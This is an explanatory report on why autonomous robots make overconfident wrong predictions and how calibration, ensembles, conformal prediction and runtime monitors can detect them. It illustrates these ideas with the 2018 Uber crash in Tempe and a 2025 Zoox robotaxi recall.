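# Overconfident wrong predictions in autonomous robots, and how a robot can detect them

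## How a robot predicts, and what it means to be overconfident

An autonomous robot is a machine that chooses its own movements from sensor data. Examples include driverless cars, drones, Moon landers and some factory arms. They all act on predictions, because their actions take effect after their sensors take measurements. A car turning left across traffic must predict where the oncoming cars will be in three seconds. A lander must estimate its height before its software can set the engine's thrust.

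Robots often make wrong predictions, and they can usually correct course a moment later. This report is about cases where the robot's software assigns a wrong prediction such a high probability of being right that its calculations don't favour slowing down, checking again or stopping.

### The prediction loop

A robot runs the same loop over and over:

1. Sense: cameras, radar, laser scanners or altimeters take measurements.
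2. Estimate: software turns the measurements into a present state, such as the robot's own position and the positions and speeds of things nearby.
3. Forecast: software projects that state forward, sometimes separately for each action the robot might take.
4. Plan: a planner compares candidate actions by their forecast results and picks one.
5. Act: motors and brakes carry it out, the world changes, and the sensors measure the result.

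The predictor is the part that does steps 2 and 3. In simulations in *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens, 2026), a small wheeled robot repeats the loop 20 times a second. Each time, it forecasts two seconds ahead, makes a new plan and executes only the first command of that plan.

A wrong prediction arises at step 2 or 3 and causes harm at steps 4 and 5. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a robot approaches an obstacle hidden behind something else. The estimate loses the obstacle's location, the forecast shows a clear path, the planner selects that path, and a delay in execution leaves too little time to stop. *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (2026) gives a milder, real example, comparing two predictors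 that feed the same planner. One does not predict that a nearby vehicle might turn right, so the planner does not account for the collision risk. The other assigns the turn a higher probability as the vehicle nears the junction, and the planner steers away from it.

Two features of the loop make prediction errors worse than they look in isolation. First, a long-horizon forecast uses each predicted moment as the input for the next, so small errors compound. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) describes this problem for robots that steer from camera images. Second, a planner searches for the path with the best forecast outcome, so it tends to favor paths that the predictor overrates. If a predictor is accurate on 399 candidate paths but greatly overrates one bad path, the planner may choose the bad one. Wang and colleagues list this among the ways model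 errors lead to unsafe decisions.

### Being wrong, and being wrong with high confidence

Confidence is the probability that a system assigns to its own prediction. Some predictors output it as a number. Others output only a single future path, like the highway forecaster that *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) starts from. A planner that treats such a path as fact is acting as if the confidence were 100%. A system is overconfident when the confidence it assigns to its predictions is higher than the rate at which they turn out to be right.

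A small calculation shows why this deserves separate treatment from plain error. Suppose a robot can brake or proceed. Braking costs 1. Proceeding costs 0 if the forecast is right and 100 if it is wrong. With confidence p in the forecast, the expected cost of proceeding is

100 × (1 − p)

which is below 1 only when p is above 0.99. So the robot proceeds above 99% confidence and otherwise brakes.

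Now let the predictor output 99.5% in situations where it is right 90% of the time. The planner computes an expected cost of 0.5 and proceeds. The true expected cost is 10. A second predictor that errs exactly as often, but outputs 90%, would make the robot brake every time, at a cost of 1. The two predictors are equally accurate, and the whole difference between 10 and 1 comes from the confidence figure. (Underconfidence costs something too. If the forecast is right 99.9% of the time and the predictor outputs 95%, the robot pays 1 for braking where proceeding would have cost 0.1 on average.)

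The calculation treats the choice as a single event, whereas a real robot gets to choose again on the next pass of the loop. That helps only while braking still works. Take a car at 40 mph (17.9 m/s), the speed that figures in a crash of a robotaxi built by the company Zoox. Braking at 6 m/s², which is firm, the car needs

17.9² / (2 × 6) ≈ 27 m

to stop, and takes about three seconds over it. Every second of delay before the brakes engage adds another 18 m. With an obstacle 40 m ahead, the software has roughly three-quarters of a second in which to abandon a wrong forecast. After that, the correct decision no longer prevents the collision, though it still softens it.

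Serfling and colleagues measured what false confidence does inside the full loop. Their simulated robot drove down a corridor 6 m wide among walking pedestrians, with a planner designed to keep the predicted collision risk under a limit. They then deliberately falsified the uncertainty figures that the planner received, both for the pedestrians' future positions and for the robot's own position. These are the results in the most crowded of three scenes:

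| Uncertainty about pedestrians | Uncertainty about own position | Predicted collision risk | Time steps in collision | Runs reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| too small | too small | 0.09% | 4.82% | 88% |
| too small | too large | 0.04% | 5.31% | 47% |
| too large | too small | 1.59% | 4.06% | 95% |
| too large | too large | 0.76% | 4.83% | 67% |

In the first row, the robot was in collision about fifty times as often as its planner predicted. "Collision" here means any moment when the robot and pedestrian were less than 0.8 m apart, and the averages include only the runs that reached the goal.

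Overstating the uncertainty about pedestrians alone gave the best success rate, but the robot slowed down and took about 57 seconds for a trip that otherwise took 47. Overstating both uncertainties made the results worse again. Serfling and colleagues attribute this to probability dilution: the predictor spreads each pedestrian's possible positions so thinly that the chance of a collision at any one spot drops below the planner's limit, and the robot speeds up. Overstating every uncertainty is therefore not a safe default. The predicted risk is also too low in all four rows of the table, including the two where the experimenters overstated the uncertainty about pedestrians.

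### Measuring calibration

A predictor is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*). Calibration differs from accuracy. If 70% of cars at a junction go straight on, a predictor that outputs "straight on, 70%" for every car is perfectly calibrated but nearly useless for telling which cars will go straight on.

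The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. Sort the predictions into bins by confidence. In each bin, take the gap between average confidence and the share of predictions that were right. Then average the gaps, weighting each bin by how many predictions it holds:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × | accuracy_b − confidence_b |

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and n is the total.

Because the ECE is an average, it can hide overconfidence in the few forecasts that lead a robot to proceed. Imagine 1,000 forecasts, of which 990 have a confidence of 80% and are right 80% of the time. The other ten have a confidence of 99.5%, and nine of them are right. The ECE is 10/1,000 × 9.5%, or about 0.1%, which is excellent. But under the penalties above, the robot brakes on the 990 and proceeds on the ten. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues suggest the maximum calibration error, which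 is the largest gap in any bin. Here it is 9.5%, though ten forecasts are far too few to estimate accuracy reliably. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) similarly point out that ECE depends on how the bins are drawn and is unreliable on small test sets.

Position forecasts need a slightly different check because they are never exactly right. A predictor typically outputs the most likely position and a region around it, and the check is whether the region contains the true position as often as it should. Many pedestrian predictors use two-dimensional Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions, for which regions of one, two and three standard deviations should contain 39%, 86% and 99% of the true positions. If fewer fall inside, the predictor is overconfident, and a path that avoids every region can still end in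 a collision.

Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell (2026), in *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors*, trained four pedestrian predictors in the standard way and then again with a training objective that rewards correct coverage. They tested both versions by placing a simulated robot into recorded crowds. With one predictor in one scene, retraining cut collisions from 20% of runs to 9%, even though the average position error rose from 1.14 m to 3.25 m, because the larger predicted regions made the robot take longer detours. In a scene filmed from a university, all four retrained predictors led to fewer collisions, but in one filmed outside a hotel, three of the four led to more. Better calibration helps on the whole but doesn't guarantee a safer robot each time, and the samples are small (44 to 108 runs per scene).

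### Why neural networks can be confident about unfamiliar things

Most modern predictors are neural networks, which are functions with millions of adjustable numbers that a training procedure tunes on examples. A network that sorts inputs into classes computes a score for each class, and a formula called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The largest probability serves as the network's confidence in its prediction.

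Guo and colleagues found that the larger networks of the mid-2010s were systematically overconfident, unlike small older ones. One network with 110 layers had an ECE of 16.53% on a set of small photographs in 100 categories. They attributed the overconfidence to the training objective, which rewards putting a high probability on the correct class. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can improve the objective only by pushing the probabilities closer to 1. During this phase, accuracy on new images kept rising slowly while the probabilities got worse. They also found a simple fix called temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by one constant chosen on data held back from training. It lowered that network's ECE to 1.26% without changing any predicted class.

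The repair assumes that new inputs resemble the held-back data. An out-of-distribution input is one unlike the model's training data, for example a kind of vehicle absent from that data. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) separates two goals for such inputs. One is to build a model that still predicts well on them. The other, which an overconfident robot fails to meet, is to detect them so that the model can output "I do not know" instead of a wrong answer.

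There is a mathematical reason why many networks lack it. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied networks built from ReLU units, which pass a positive number through unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Such a network is a patchwork of linear functions. Start at the origin, move outward in almost any direction, and after some distance the input stays inside a single patch forever. From there on each class score changes in proportion to distance, so the gap between the top score and the rest keeps widening. With two classes and a gap g, softmax gives the leading class a confidence of

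1 / (1 + e^(−g))

A gap of 2 between the scores gives 88% confidence, a gap of 4 gives 98% and a gap of 10 gives 99.995%. As inputs move far from everything the network has learned, the gap grows and confidence climbs towards 100%, whereas a safety engineer would want it to fall. Temperature scaling doesn't help, because dividing the scores by a constant only means that inputs have to be further away before confidence reaches the same level.

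The theorem requires inputs of unlimited size, so it doesn't apply directly to camera images, whose pixel values have a maximum. Hein and colleagues tested images separately. A network trained on ten categories of animals and vehicles had an average confidence of 95% on new images of those categories. Its average confidence was 80% on photographs of house numbers, where no answer could be right, and 83% on smoothed random noise. After they trained it to give low confidence on noise, its confidence on noise dropped to 10%, the lowest possible with ten categories, but its confidence on photographs of other everyday objects stayed at 76%. Training on stand-ins for unfamiliar inputs is still a standard remedy, but good stand-ins are hard to choose because nobody can list in advance what a robot will meet. *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026) still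 treats that choice as a research problem.

Newer networks are not always overconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three recent image classifiers with three older ones on standard photographs and on 97 altered or shifted versions of them. The recent ones tended to be underconfident on familiar images and became better calibrated as the images got worse, while the older ones went from overconfident to extremely overconfident. Recalibration worked well on familiar images but made calibration worse under heavy distortion. For one recent model, temperature scaling increased the calibration error at the two highest severity levels. Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic changes, such as a different hospital scanner or a different location for wildlife cameras. Models that started from a large pretrained network were consistently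 better calibrated than models trained from scratch. However, improvements in calibration on changed data often came with worse calibration on familiar data.

These findings all concern image classification, and it is an open question how far they apply to forecasts of moving traffic. They do make "neural networks are overconfident" too crude as a general rule in 2026. Robotics still has a problem, though, because a good calibration score on familiar data is little evidence of good calibration when conditions change.

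### Two kinds of uncertainty, and ensembles

A driver waiting at a junction may turn left or right, and may not have decided yet. No amount of training data settles which. This is aleatoric uncertainty, the chance in the world itself. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more data of the right kind would shrink it. For a forecast position the two add up, with each expressed as a variance (the average squared deviation):

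total variance = aleatoric variance + epistemic variance

A predictor can learn aleatoric uncertainty from how much the behavior of similar drivers varies in its training data. Epistemic uncertainty concerns the cases missing from that data, so a single network provides no direct measure of it.

An ensemble is the most common workaround. Engineers train several copies of the model separately, from different random starting points or on different samples of the data, and run all of them on the same input. The copies should agree where the training data constrained the answer, and they tend to disagree elsewhere because each generalizes differently. Suppose five models predict that a car will travel 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22 m in two seconds, and each estimates an aleatoric variance of 1 m². The variance among the five predictions is 2 m², so the total variance is 3 m² and the standard deviation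 is about 1.7 m. If all five had predicted 20 m, the standard deviation would have been 1 m.

Roschewitz and colleagues found that ensembling improved calibration on both familiar and changed data, whichever other method they combined it with. However, *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees* (2025) points out that an ensemble multiplies the processing and memory a vehicle needs. An ensemble can also miss errors, because models trained on similar data can agree on the same wrong answer.

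### Turning past errors into a margin

Conformal prediction takes another route. It ignores how the predictor arrived at its confidence and looks only at how large its errors have been. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, set out the most common version, split conformal prediction, which goes like this for a position forecast:

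1. Collect n cases that played no part in training. For each, measure the distance between the forecast and what happened.
2. Sort the n errors from smallest to largest.
3. For a margin that should hold with probability 1 − α, compute (n + 1) × (1 − α), round up, and take the error at that rank.

With 99 past errors and a target of 90%, the rank is 100 × 0.9 = 90. If the 90th smallest error is 1.4 m, then the margin is 1.4 m, and the next true position will lie within 1.4 m of its forecast with a probability of at least 90%. This is because the new error joins the 99 old ones to make 100, and if nothing distinguishes it from them, it is equally likely to hold any of the 100 ranks. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This holds even for a bad predictor, but its margin will be wide.

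A planner can add this margin directly to its safety distance. If it must stay 2 m away from a pedestrian and the margin is 1.4 m, it stays 3.4 m away from the forecast position. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) scores each past path by the largest error along it, so that one margin covers every moment of the next path.

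The formula also requires more past cases for higher confidence. The braking example needed 99% confidence. With 99 past errors, the rank for 99% is 99, so the margin is the largest recorded error. For 99.5%, the rank is 100, but there are only 99 errors, so the method returns an infinite margin. A finite margin at that level requires at least 199 past cases. A neural network can output 99.5% even when its training data contained nothing comparable.

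The guarantee has two limits. First, it holds only on average across cases. If 80 forecasts out of 90 concern straight roads and hold 95% of the time, while the ten at junctions hold half the time, the overall rate is still 90%. Second, it assumes exchangeability, meaning that the old cases and the new one were equally likely to arrive in any order. Robot data routinely violate this assumption, because successive moments of one drive resemble each other, sensors drift, parts wear and the weather changes. The robot's own behaviour can violate it too. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues give the example of pedestrians crossing in front of a slow car, whose recorded movements don't show how they react when the car accelerates. A tighter margin lets the car drive more assertively, which changes how people react, so the margin no longer fits their movements. To correct for this, the researchers bound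 how much people's movements can change in response to each change of plan, and widen the margin accordingly.

### Two sources of warning

Two signals can warn a robot about a bad prediction. Before the event, the signal is the model's own uncertainty, which can appear as low confidence, a wide prediction region, or differing predictions within an ensemble. After the event, it is the prediction error, the difference between the prediction and the sensor readings.

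The model's own uncertainty estimate is available early enough that the robot can still choose any response. But it comes from the same training as the prediction, and the ReLU result shows how it can fail on exactly the inputs where the prediction is worst. Observed error doesn't depend on the model's uncertainty estimate. Suppose a model predicts a car's position half a second ahead with a typical error of 0.2 m, and half a second later the car is 1 m from the predicted position. Dividing the squared error by the predicted variance gives 25, where the long-run average in each direction should be 1. One such value might be bad luck, but several in a row are hard to explain that way. Serfling and colleagues used this ratio to confirm that the uncertainties they had falsified were wrong.

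A robot needs time to observe its prediction error, and at 40 mph it travels 9 m in half a second. The error is also ambiguous, because a gap between prediction and measurement doesn't show which one is wrong.

Either warning is useful only if something acts on it. A runtime monitor is software that watches a robot while it operates and raises an alarm when its predictions or actions look unreliable. The monitor needs a threshold for raising the alarm, which conformal prediction can set. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) uses only successful runs to set the threshold for a two-armed robot. This limits the rate of false alarms as long as conditions stay the same, but it doesn't limit the rate of missed failures. After an alarm, the robot stops relying on its plan and switches to a fallback, such as braking, retreating, pulling over or asking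 a person. The fallback also depends on an estimate of the situation, and it can be the wrong move.

Three questions therefore apply to any case in which a robot acted on a confident and wrong prediction:

1. Was there evidence, before or during the event, that the prediction was wrong?
2. Did any part of the system use that evidence?
3. Was a safe action still available when it did, or when it could have?

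## The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed 49-year-old Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first recorded case of a self-driving car killing a pedestrian. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) had fitted with its own automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that drive a vehicle without a human driver. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

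The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the ADS detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 107 m away, and tracked her until the car hit her. The ADS reported no sensor faults, but it failed to predict correctly where she was going.

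### The last six seconds

Herzberg was walking from the car's left to its right. She crossed two left-turn lanes and the left through lane, then entered the right-hand lane, where the car was.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path | Car's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None; not in the car's way | Drives on |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar, a laser scanner) | Stationary; not in the car's way | Drives on |
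| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary; not in the car's way | Drives on |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the left through lane | Drives on |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left through lane | Drives on |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary; not in the car's way | Drives on |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left through lane | Drives on |
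| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary; partly in the car's way | Plans to steer around her on the right |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; fully in its way | Detects an emergency and suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; fully in its way | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | Operator takes the wheel |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after impact. The car had slowed slightly before the emergency because its route turned right at the next junction, not in response to Herzberg.

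The NTSB published no confidence figures for these forecasts, but the car's behavior implies high confidence, because it kept driving at about 45 mph while an object it could not identify moved toward its lane.

### Why each forecast started afresh

The ADS predicted an object's path from its tracking history, meaning its earlier positions, and a goal based on its label. For instance, a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane usually got the goal of traveling along that lane. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the tracking history. An object labeled "other" also had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path.

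Both inputs to the forecast, past positions and an assumed goal, failed for Herzberg. Each time the software changed her label, it discarded the positions that showed her moving sideways and usually forecast that she would stay still. When a label lasted a little longer, the software combined a fraction of a second of history with a goal along the lane, at right angles to her real direction. The forecast alternated between these two errors, and neither put her in the car's path.

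The road layout gives an idea of how much information about Herzberg's movement the software discarded. She covered about 9 m in the 5.6 seconds, or 1.6 m per second. Between the first lidar detection and the first "bicycle" label, she moved more than 4 m sideways, the width of a lane. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software again had no history for her, so it treated her as stationary and planned to pass her on the right, the side she was walking toward. That plan became impossible 0.3 seconds later.

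Even if the software had labeled Herzberg a pedestrian, it might not have predicted that she would cross. It assigned pedestrians a goal only when they were near a crosswalk, because its designers had not provided for jaywalking. It could still predict a crossing from a person's measured velocity, but only while it kept labeling that person a pedestrian, and it never gave Herzberg that label. Yet ATG expected jaywalking and trained its operators to watch for it.

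### The relabeling as a warning

An object can't change from a vehicle into a bicycle, so if software gives it both labels, a program can tell that at least one is wrong without knowing which. The table contains five label changes, plus several more between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds before impact. The software also made an observable prediction error. At 5.2 seconds before impact, it predicted that the object would stay where it was, but a second later the object was about 1.6 m from that spot. The ADS didn't use the label changes or the prediction error to slow the car.

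*Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) cites this crash as a reason to check for such contradictions while a system runs. Its "model assertions" are short programs that examine a model's inputs and outputs and flag likely errors, for example when an object in a video rapidly changes class. In tests on driving, video, television news and heart recordings, 88% to 100% of each assertion's flags pointed to real errors. The model had made some of these errors with high confidence, so a monitor based on confidence would miss them. *TRIM* (2026), which presents a monitor for lidar detectors, gives another reason not to rely on confidence. A detector that misses an object entirely may produce no output that could have a confidence score.

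A monitor can detect a change in an object's label only if the object is tracked from one sighting to the next. *Monitoring Object Detection Abnormalities via Data-Label and Post-Algorithm Abstractions* (2021) describes a monitor that compares an object's class between consecutive frames. Its guarantee holds only if the tracker's position error stays within a known bound. For such a monitor to work, ATG's software would have had to keep tracking Herzberg as the same object each time it relabeled her, instead of treating her as a new one.

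A driving system can also drop a pedestrian from its forecasts without relabeling her. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) reports a simulated crash involving Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. Apollo detected a pedestrian, then failed to detect her for a few frames and made a new plan that didn't account for her. By the time it detected her again, it was too late to stop.

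It is harder to say how useful a label alarm would have been in Tempe, because that depends on how often ATG's software changed its labels for harmless objects, and the NTSB did not publish a rate. If the labels changed often, a car that braked each time would have been undrivable.

### One second of suppressed braking

ATG's designers had already encountered the false-alarm problem at the emergency stage. They defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. When the software detected one, it suppressed braking for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could take over during that second, but the software did not alert the operator when it began.

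ATG told the NTSB that it added this "action suppression" because the ADS might detect hazards that did not exist and make extreme maneuvers to avoid them. The worry was reasonable. In the 18 months before the crash, ATG's cars had 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. The NTSB did not attribute those to false alarms, but they show what needless hard braking in traffic can lead to. (Apollo, in the simulations above, also stopped for an obstacle that wasn't there.)

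After the one-second period, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, even if braking harder would have softened the impact.

These two rules worked badly together. The one-second delay filtered out false alarms, but it also normally made a real collision harder to avoid, unless the other party moved out of the way. By the time the delay ended, real emergencies tended to need more than the permitted braking, and in those cases the car would not brake hard. In Tempe, the car covered about 19 of its last 22 m during that second.

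IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* points out that the car could still have braked to reduce the impact. How much this would have helped depends on how quickly the car was allowed to increase its braking. At the limit of 5 m/s³, the brakes take 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², and the car had 1.2 seconds before impact. Braking immediately under that limit would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph. Under the 20 m/s³ limit that ATG adopted later, the impact speed would have been in the low 20s. Removing the suppression without also raising the limit would therefore have made a modest difference.

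### The protections that were missing

The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Both switched off whenever ATG's system was driving. Volvo and ATG considered them incompatible with ATG's system because the Volvo and ATG radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not prioritize between competing commands.

Volvo later simulated the crash with its system active, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and began braking 1.4 seconds before impact. The car avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo was testing its own product. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organization, got a similar result when it tested the same model on a closed course with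 a moving dummy. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

ATG had also reduced the number of operators in each test car. Until the autumn of 2017 there were two, one to watch the road and one to log events. ATG then gave both jobs to a single operator, with a tablet to make the logging easier.

That left the operator as the main safeguard in an emergency, and she was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before impact and up again about 1 second before. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and react in time to prevent the crash.

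### What the NTSB concluded

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the ADS because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It listed three contributing failures by ATG: inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators, and no adequate measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that rarely fails. It traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. ATG had no safety division or safety plan. It had cameras pointed at its operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the footage. The NTSB also cited Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as contributing factors.

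The NTSB discussed the faulty forecasts in a finding that ATG did not adequately manage the foreseeable risk from its system's limitations. It did not include them in its statement of probable cause. The NTSB reasoned that a system under development will make errors, so the developer needs other layers of protection to catch them.

The human-factors specialist Marc Green finds it inexplicable that the NTSB named the operator as the probable cause and Uber only as a contributor. In *Death By Uber 4*, he argues that a loss of vigilance was inevitable after dozens of routine trips on the same route. The NTSB's own description of people as very poor at monitoring automation supports his argument, but the operator was also breaking a company rule against phone use. The timeline doesn't settle the dispute, because an attentive operator, Volvo's braking system or a correct forecast could each probably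 have prevented the death.

The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled with Herzberg's family out of court. In *What's my role?*, Ryan et al. (2024) regard the settlement as a missed chance to test who bears civil liability when automated driving systems fail.

### Would the later changes have left time to stop?

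ATG stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018. By then it had changed the parts of the ADS that failed in Tempe:

- The software kept an object's history when its label changed.
- It could give a pedestrian the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk.
- It no longer suppressed emergency braking, and it braked even when that would only soften an impact.
- Volvo's warning and braking systems stayed on.

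Uber also went back to two operators per car, added a camera that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds, and set up a safety department.

ATG ran the crash data through its September 2018 software. In this simulation, the ADS identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, predicted her crossing and braked early enough to avoid her. The result is encouraging, but it can't show what keeping the history would have done by itself. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a factual report from the same investigation, notes that the new version contained other changes too. Correctly labeling her would also have removed much of the original problem.

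The timeline allows a rough test of each change separately. From 44.6 mph, under the original braking limits, the car would have travelled about 26 m while its braking built up and another 16 m before stopping, or 42 m in all. The distances below are calculated from the car's recorded speeds.

| Possible trigger for braking | Seconds before impact | Distance left | Room to stop in 42 m? |
|---|---|---|---|
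| Straight-line forecast from one second of lidar history | 4.2 | about 80 m | Yes |
| Third change of label | 3.8 | about 72 m | Yes |
| A further second of switching labels | 2.7 | about 50 m | Yes, narrowly |
| Actual detection of the emergency | 1.2 | about 22 m | No |

The first row assumes that the software extends Herzberg's measured motion in a straight line. An error of 0.3 m/s in her speed would shift the forecast by about 1.3 m, which would still put her in the car's lane when the car arrives. But ATG's software also used goals, and it might have given more weight to a goal of traveling along the lane than to a second of sideways movement. Keeping the history would have left ample time to stop if the forecast had given it enough weight.

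A car can brake when its labels for an object are inconsistent, even if its forecast is wrong, and it doesn't have to make an emergency stop. If the Uber car had braked at only 2 m/s² from the third label change, it would have reached the crossing point about a second later than it did, at less than 25 mph, and Herzberg would have been roughly 1.6 m further on. That might have been just enough for her to get clear. Most of the collisions avoided in Volvo's simulation were avoided in the same way, because the car slowed and the pedestrian walked out of its path.

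A false alarm would then cause a few seconds of mild braking, which is much easier to tolerate than a needless emergency stop. It is still unknown whether this would be tolerable at 45 mph in ordinary traffic. ATG reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the suppression, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh.

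## Robotaxi crashes caused by wrong forecasts of other vehicles

The NTSB's record of the Tempe crash gives the software's forecast at each moment. The public evidence on later robotaxi crashes is less detailed, consisting mainly of recall filings, a few pages each, that the companies wrote themselves. A recall filing is a notice that a manufacturer must send to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) after finding a safety defect. To fix a defect, the robotaxi company installs new software on the fleet it owns, and in the four cases compared here it had done so before it filed.

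All four cases began with a wrong forecast of what another vehicle would do. Only one filing, from Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox, names confidence as the problem.

### The car that stopped at the edge of the lane

On April 8, 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi hit a passenger car in Las Vegas. Nobody was hurt. In the situation behind the crash, according to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), a car edges out of a driveway at right angles to the road, approaches the robotaxi's lane and then stops. The software may make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car will continue into the lane, and plan the robotaxi's path around that prediction.

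Zoox described the maneuver in a public statement quoted in Fox Business' *Amazon's Zoox recalls robotaxi for software update after Las Vegas crash*. The robotaxi slowed down and steered right, presumably to pass behind a car after the car had crossed in front of it. But the car stopped in the shoulder lane, so the robotaxi was now heading toward it. The robotaxi braked hard but still hit the car.

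According to Zoox, the other driver was fully yielding, so the robotaxi would apparently have been safe if it had stayed in its lane. Swerving right is a good plan only if the other car keeps going. Braking early instead works whether the car continues or stops, and delays the robotaxi by a few seconds. Swerving therefore makes sense only when the predictor assigns a very high probability to the car continuing.

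Was there any basis for such a high probability? Zoox's two accounts differ on how the car was moving. In the statement it was "quickly approaching" the lane, while in the filing such cars encroach "incrementally" and "creep forward". (The filing describes a type of situation and the statement a single event, which may explain the difference.) Neither version supports near-certainty:

- A car creeping at 2 m/s can stop within 0.7 m under ordinary braking of 3 m/s². Until it reaches the lane, it may do either.
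- A car arriving at 8 m/s needs almost 11 m and 2.7 seconds to stop at the same rate. Its speed would have been falling for more than two seconds before it stood still, and the robotaxi's sensors could have measured that.

Zoox published no timeline, so nobody outside the company can tell how long before the collision the car began to slow.

### Why the fault appeared only above 40 mph

Zoox does not explain this threshold in the filing. The most likely reason for it is stopping distance, which grows faster than speed. The figures below assume that the software takes one second to abandon its forecast and that the robotaxi then brakes at 6 m/s².

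| Speed | Distance covered during the delay | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 11 m | 10 m | 22 m |
| 35 mph | 16 m | 20 m | 36 m |
| 45 mph | 20 m | 34 m | 54 m |

If the other car stops 40 m ahead, a robotaxi traveling at 35 mph stops 4 m short of it, but one traveling at 45 mph hits it at about 29 mph. Swerving also lengthens the stopping distance, because a tire that is turning the car has less grip left for slowing it.

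If this explanation is right, the software makes the same wrong forecast at lower speeds but has time to recover, and the safe speed depends on conditions. On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s² of braking, the robotaxi would need 46 m to stop from 35 mph and would no longer do so in time.

Alternatively, the forecast itself might get worse at higher speeds. The predictor might use the robotaxi's own speed as an input, or its training data might contain few driveways on fast roads. Zoox's wording fits either explanation.

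### Zoox's response

The company's chronology covers a little over three weeks:

- April 8: Zoox stopped all its driverless vehicles, in every city.
- April 10: Its engineers concluded from simulation and analysis that the problem arose only above 40 mph. Driverless operation resumed in areas where the top speed was below that, but not on the faster Las Vegas routes.
- April 11: They confirmed the root cause, wrote a software update, and began testing it in simulation and on test cars with human drivers.
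- April 13: Zoox reported the crash to NHTSA.
- April 15: The update passed the company's safety checks.
- April 16 and 17: Zoox installed it on all its vehicles on public roads and resumed full operation.
- April 17 and 23: Its safety committee met and decided on a recall, covering 270 vehicles. Zoox filed it on May 1.

It was sensible to limit speed before repairing the software, because the limit worked before anyone had confirmed the cause. However, the affected software had been on public roads since August 2024, and the filing contains no record of an earlier warning.

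Zoox describes the repair only as an update that addresses the issue, so it is unclear which other situations it helps with. Engineers could have trained the predictor on more cars in driveways, which would help mainly in that situation. They could also have lowered its confidence whenever a slow vehicle might do either of two things, or made the planner keep room to stop for the less likely one. Those two changes would also help in situations that nobody has anticipated.

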